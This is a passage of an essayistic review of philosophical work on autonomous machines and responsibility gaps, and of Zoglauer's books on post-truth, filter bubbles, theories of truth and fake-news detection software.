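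Lauwaert and Oimann accept the fourth step for today's machines but reject the first. Their counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but he knew that one was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive, so he is responsible for the injury. They require three things instead of control, namely a causal link to the harm, the ability to deliberate and decide, and knowledge of what might happen.

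The owner of a self-driving car can meet all of these conditions. She chose to use it, and she knows, or should know, that such cars sometimes hit cyclists, even if she cannot predict when. The same goes for a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and knows that it may kill civilians.

In their summary, the authors deny that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap, but this reply shows only that a lack of control does not *necessarily* create one. They concede that there may be a gap when the consequences are unforeseeable. Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning in use, which are the most likely to do something nobody could foresee.

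The comparison with epilepsy is also weaker for a safe car than for a dangerous one. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy because he took a risk he should not have taken, but the owner of a self-driving car may be reducing the risk to others by not driving herself. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that Waymo had found its driverless taxis, which were operating on city streets, were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

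A passenger in one of these taxis is hardly more to blame for a crash than a passenger on a train. The company is more plausibly to blame, since it chose the software and knows most about its failures. If it took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the same can be true when a tyre bursts, so this gap in responsibility would not be peculiar to autonomous machines.

Who must pay is a separate question, because German law generally holds the keeper of a vehicle liable for injuries it causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong.

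Lauwaert and Oimann also argue that a responsibility gap would not necessarily be a problem. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent a repetition, and having a programmer repair the system may be enough for that. Another is to affirm the victim's dignity, which they say a funeral can also do. The first point is convincing, at least where the programmer can find the fault. But a funeral is a poor substitute for punishment, which Lauwaert and Oimann themselves say is meant to mark the death as a wrong. A funeral honours the dead person without doing this, since people also hold funerals for those who die of old age.

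## Truth, fake news and algorithms

*Konstruierte Wahrheiten* ("Constructed truths"; Zoglauer, 2021) covers fake news, the algorithms that choose people's news, theories of truth, and the relation between information and knowledge. It also covers the epistemology, or theory of knowledge, of the "post-factual". Like the English "post-truth", this term describes public debate in which facts count for little. Donald Trump is a recurring example in the book. Gunnar Wolf, who reviewed the English version for *Computing Reviews* in March 2024, thinks Zoglauer wrote it in response to the events of 2020, when the pandemic drove people into isolation and online communication.

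The machine-translation service DeepL produced the English text of *Constructed Truths* (2023), and a human then revised it, mainly for content. The German text is therefore a more reliable source for the exact wording of definitions. Zoglauer (2025) published a second German edition of 232 pages. It has six chapters, compared with four in the English version, including separate chapters on filter bubbles and echo chambers, conspiracy theories, and fake news. The publisher's summary does not mention language models, but the book may still discuss them.

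### Algorithmic gatekeepers

Editors used to decide which stories reached the public. As Wolf retells the first chapter, the internet initially seemed to make them unnecessary, and people briefly enjoyed a utopia in which they could tell one another anything. Then "algorithmic gatekeepers" took over the editors' task. This software selects the news and posts each user sees, favouring whatever the user has already shown an interest in.

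A simple model, which is not Zoglauer's, illustrates how quickly this can distort what a reader sees. Suppose she clicks on 60% of the stories that cast doubt on global warming and 30% of those that do not. Her feed starts with equal numbers of both, and each day the software divides it in proportion to the previous day's clicks. The doubting stories outnumber the others by two to one on the second day, four to one on the third and eight to one on the fourth, although her taste has not changed.

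In Zoglauer's account, personalisation increases polarisation and helps communities to form around a shared narrative. These communities become echo chambers in which conspiracy theories and science denial grow, and science denial peaked during the pandemic. Readers come to decide by purely subjective criteria whether global warming is fact or propaganda. The last stage is post-truth, in which nobody can tell truth from falsehood and rational discussion becomes impossible.

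Filter bubbles and echo chambers are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Software creates a filter bubble by selecting what someone sees. The reader in the model is in one, and she may not know what her feed leaves out. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear their own opinions from one another, which also happens in clubs and villages without any algorithm. More stories from the other side would get the reader out of her filter bubble. They would have much less effect in an echo chamber whose members distrust outsiders, because these people can take a newspaper's denial as proof that the newspaper belongs to the conspiracy. Echo chambers therefore explain better than filter bubbles why conspiracy theories survive, and algorithms account for less of that survival.

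The media scholar Axel Bruns goes further in *Are Filter Bubbles Real?*, arguing that people severely overstate the influence of both out of a wider moral panic about social media. He also argues that blaming platforms distracts from the more serious problems of populism and extreme polarisation. The model above assumes that the reader gets all her news from one feed, and relaxing this assumption supports Bruns on the first point. If half of her news comes from television and colleagues, and that half is evenly balanced, about 30% of what she hears on the fourth day still goes against the doubters.

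The German sociologist Nils Kumkar suspects that false beliefs are no more widespread than they used to be. He thinks the institutions that observe society have instead been unsettled by how little their knowledge matters in political conflicts. If he is right, Zoglauer's account explains a rise in false belief that did not happen, although algorithms could still change which false beliefs people hold.

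### Four theories of truth

Wolf had expected a book about how today's media produce post-truth thinking. He enjoyed what he read but found it much more abstract, because Zoglauer soon moves on to whether truth exists objectively or is a social construct.

Philosophers have proposed several theories of truth, and a fake-news detector would work differently under each. Such a detector might, for example, assess Trump's claim that the crowd at his January 2017 inauguration stretched back to the Washington Monument, which aerial photographs contradicted.

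According to the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it corresponds to reality. Trump's claim is true only if people filled the space as far as the monument, whatever anyone believes. Most people understand truth this way, but the theory is hard for the detector to apply because software cannot observe a past crowd. It can only compare the claim with photographs, passenger numbers and reports, any of which may be wrong.

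According to the coherence theory, a statement is true if it fits into a consistent system of statements. This suits software, which can check a claim against millions of others. The detector would find three statements that cannot all be true:

- The crowd reached the monument.
- The photographs show large gaps in front of it.
- The photographs are genuine and show the crowd at its largest.

Most people give up the first belief, but a loyal supporter can make his beliefs just as consistent by giving up the last and deciding that the press used pictures from earlier in the day. The detector's label therefore depends on whose statements it started from.

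The consensus theory defines truth as agreement. If actual agreement is enough, a poll can supply the detector's answer, and the claim may count as true among Trump's voters and false among everyone else. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher most closely associated with the theory, instead required the agreement that people would reach in an ideal discussion, free from pressure, which no detector can measure.

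Constructivists hold that people make knowledge rather than find it. In the version Wolf describes, each person builds it from her own experience, while social constructivists say that groups and institutions build it. A radical social constructivist would say that newspapers and fact-checkers made Trump's claim false by rejecting it. The detector would then help create the fact it reports, so it is hard to see how its label could be wrong. A moderate one says only that people construct concepts such as "full", by deciding how densely people must stand before a space counts as full. Once they have decided, whether the space was full depends on the crowd, so this view is compatible with the correspondence theory of truth.

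### Second-hand knowledge

In the final chapter, Zoglauer asks whether people have knowledge just because they can look it up. For example, he asks whether someone without medical training can diagnose an illness by carefully searching medical databases.

People can draw false conclusions from true information if they lack the training to interpret it. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a certain rash appears in 90% of patients and 1% of healthy people. A man with the rash reads that 90% of patients have it and concludes that he is probably ill. But in a city of a million, 90 people have the rash because of the disease and 9,999 healthy people also have it, so his chance of being ill is below 1%.

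Someone who asks a doctor whether a medical claim is true still has to trust the doctor. Most of what anyone knows about science is second-hand in this way, including what scientists know about other fields. To decide what is true, people therefore soon have to decide whom to believe, and Zoglauer disagrees sharply with Steve Fuller on this question.

### Science as a power game

Fuller is a leading figure in science and technology studies, which examines science as a social activity. Zoglauer criticises Fuller's book *Post-Truth* (2018) in the opening chapter of *Truth and Fake in the Post-Factual Digital Age* (2023), which he edited with Peter Klimczak. Zoglauer reads Fuller as defending truth relativism, the view that a statement's truth depends on a group, standpoint or framework. He also takes Fuller to regard science as a game in which power decides what is true. Trump is particularly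 good at this game because he knows how to pass off his personal opinions as definite truth. Zoglauer argues that relativism and scepticism about science help bring about a post-truth society and may threaten democracy.

Fuller explains his position in an article against another critic, William Lynch. He starts from the "symmetry principle", formally introduced by the sociologist David Bloor in 1976, which requires researchers to describe every party to a dispute from that party's own standpoint and then study the clash between them. Fuller objects that so-called scientific realists break this rule by judging all other views by the science of the day, which makes the nature of reality depend on the moods of the scientific establishment. He holds that all perspectives are equal in principle, and that which one serves as the standard depends on who controls the "rules of the game". In his view,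 this control is temporary because any standard must eventually prove itself against its competitors.

The losers of a scientific dispute can also regain influence. Max Planck, the most eminent physicist of the day, vilified Ernst Mach, but Mach's critical history of mechanics later inspired Einstein and Heisenberg to overturn Newtonian physics.

Fuller distinguishes this from relativism as philosophers normally understand it, in which each community has its own closed worldview. He says that people belong to several groups at once and can change their frame of reference. To illustrate, he pairs terms that describe the same thing from opposite sides, such as "expert consensus" and "groupthink", or "common sense" and "filter bubble". On this view, Zoglauer already takes sides in his account of the gatekeepers.

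The problem with Fuller's position is that "prove itself" can mean two things. In 1919 astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, and the result favoured Einstein over Newton. If a theory has to pass tests like this, something other than power decides whether it succeeds. But Zoglauer's description is fair if the winners may also choose the test, because proving oneself then means no more than winning.

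A similar problem affects Fuller's defence of democracy. He thinks a healthy democracy tolerates sudden reversals, such as the Brexit vote and Trump's victory in 2016, and adds that the United States reversed again in 2020. That year Joe Biden won Georgia by fewer than 12,000 votes out of about five million. The result could remove a president only because the vote count did not depend on what those in power wanted. This supports Zoglauer's worry about democracy better than complaints about Trump's style do.

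His other claim, that relativism helped to *cause* the post-truth society, is harder to establish, but even Fuller largely agrees with it. Fuller writes that academics taught postmodernism to a generation that now practises it on social media, and he welcomes this as an extension of democracy. The review *A Different Perspective on Post-Truth* (2020) is sympathetic to this view and quotes Fuller as calling the bad consequences growing pains. Omodeo, in a more critical review of Fuller's book, also thinks that the idea of truth as changeable has moved from the universities into public debate. Anthony Duben, the second reviewer of *Constructed Truths* in *Computing Reviews*, compares post-truth thinking to a virus that has escaped from a laboratory. He therefore recommends the book to people outside philosophy, even if it is the only philosophy book they read that decade.

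The media scholar Bernhard Pörksen disagrees. In *Die neuen Wahrheitskriege* ("The new truth wars"), he argues that critics of postmodernism and constructivism misjudge the influence of such theories on Trump and Vladimir Putin because they cannot detach themselves from specialised academic debates. He has a point, since politicians lied long before postmodernism, and a politician who says something false about a crowd usually wants people to believe it is true, which does not fit well with relativism. To show that the theories mattered, critics would have to trace how they reached campaign staff or voters, because a resemblance between how theorists and politicians talk is not enough evidence.

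### A possible way out of relativism

According to the publisher's description of *Constructed Truths*, Zoglauer wants to show how people can escape relativism, which suggests that he is not a radical constructivist despite the book's title. His alternative is most likely perspectival realism, since the last part of his chapter on Fuller has that heading and follows parts on ontological relativism and the limits of relativism. The position is well known in the philosophy of science, but it is unclear how he develops it.

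Massimi (2020) places perspectival realism between "objectivist" realism and relativism. An objectivist realist holds that facts about the world, such as the existence of electrons, do not depend on anyone's perspective, but this makes it hard to see how anyone could know that a theory is true. A relativist holds that claims such as "electrons have half-integral spin" depend on the scientific perspective that people currently accept. Perspectival realists usually hold that the facts are independent of perspective but that people's knowledge of them is not.

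Trump's crowd shows how this might work. A photograph taken near the ground shows an unbroken mass of heads, while one taken from high above shows gaps. Both pictures are genuine. A relativist might say that the space was full from one standpoint and half empty from the other. A perspectival realist can explain that people in front hide the gaps from the lower camera, and so can use both pictures to work out where people were standing. The explanation also gives a reason to prefer the view from above on this question.

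This answer is less convincing when no such explanation is available. Two economists may disagree about unemployment because they use different models, and neither may be able to show what the other's model leaves out. Perspectival realists can still say that one of the economists is wrong, but they cannot say which one.

### Philosophy and fake detection

The volume's editors also want software to detect fakes faster and stop them from spreading, but point out that this requires a way to distinguish fakes from facts and both from fiction. They hope the humanities can help computer scientists draw these distinctions. Klimczak has qualifications in the natural sciences, according to the author note to Klimczak and Zoglauer, and contributed the chapter that comes closest to combining the humanities and computer science.

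Klimczak treats the world that a text represents as a set of propositions and defines fact, fiction and fake through relations between such sets. To compare a text with reality, he also needs a set for the real world, which he builds from represented worlds that have proved reliable enough. He adds a third truth value for propositions that are neither true nor false. His method looks closer to coherence than to correspondence, because it compares representations with other representations. It also uses only the content of a text, which makes it easier to implement on a computer, but many people would say that a novel and a fake report can contain the same sentences and differ only in whether the writer means to deceive.

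A model of the real world is only as reliable as its sources, as another chapter illustrates. Andreas Neumann examines the case of Dieter Hötger, whom East Germany imprisoned in 1962 for trying to bring his wife and her children to West Berlin through a tunnel. The official media called the Berlin Wall an "Anti-Fascist Protection Wall". A fake news detector that relied on those media would have flagged Hötger's account as fake.

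Other authors wrote the three chapters on software. Albert Pritzkau and Ulrich Schade describe a tool that marks possible fake news with a warning, but only on certain topics. Katrin Hartwig and Christian Reuter compare black-box detectors, which hide the reasons for their results, with white-box detectors, which show them. They report that black-box detectors are much more accurate, but that white-box detectors seem better at avoiding reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pressured. Their own browser plugin, TrustyTweet, shows politically neutral warnings and leaves the judgement to the user. This may matter more than accuracy in an echo chamber, where people are likely to distrust a verdict from outside.

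NewsDeps, a program by Felix Hamborg and colleagues, uses methods from plagiarism detection to measure how similar news articles are. It arranges the articles by date and links similar ones so readers can see which earlier reports an article drew on, but it does not try to label anything as true or false. Tracing sources this way helps with second-hand knowledge, because ten articles that all copy one agency report are only one piece of evidence.

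Wiegerling (2024) published a two-page review of the volume in the German journal *MEDIENwissenschaft*. The review's catalogue keywords are fake, hoax, post-factual politics, correspondence theory and truth relativism. None refers to software, so he may have concentrated on the philosophical half of the book.
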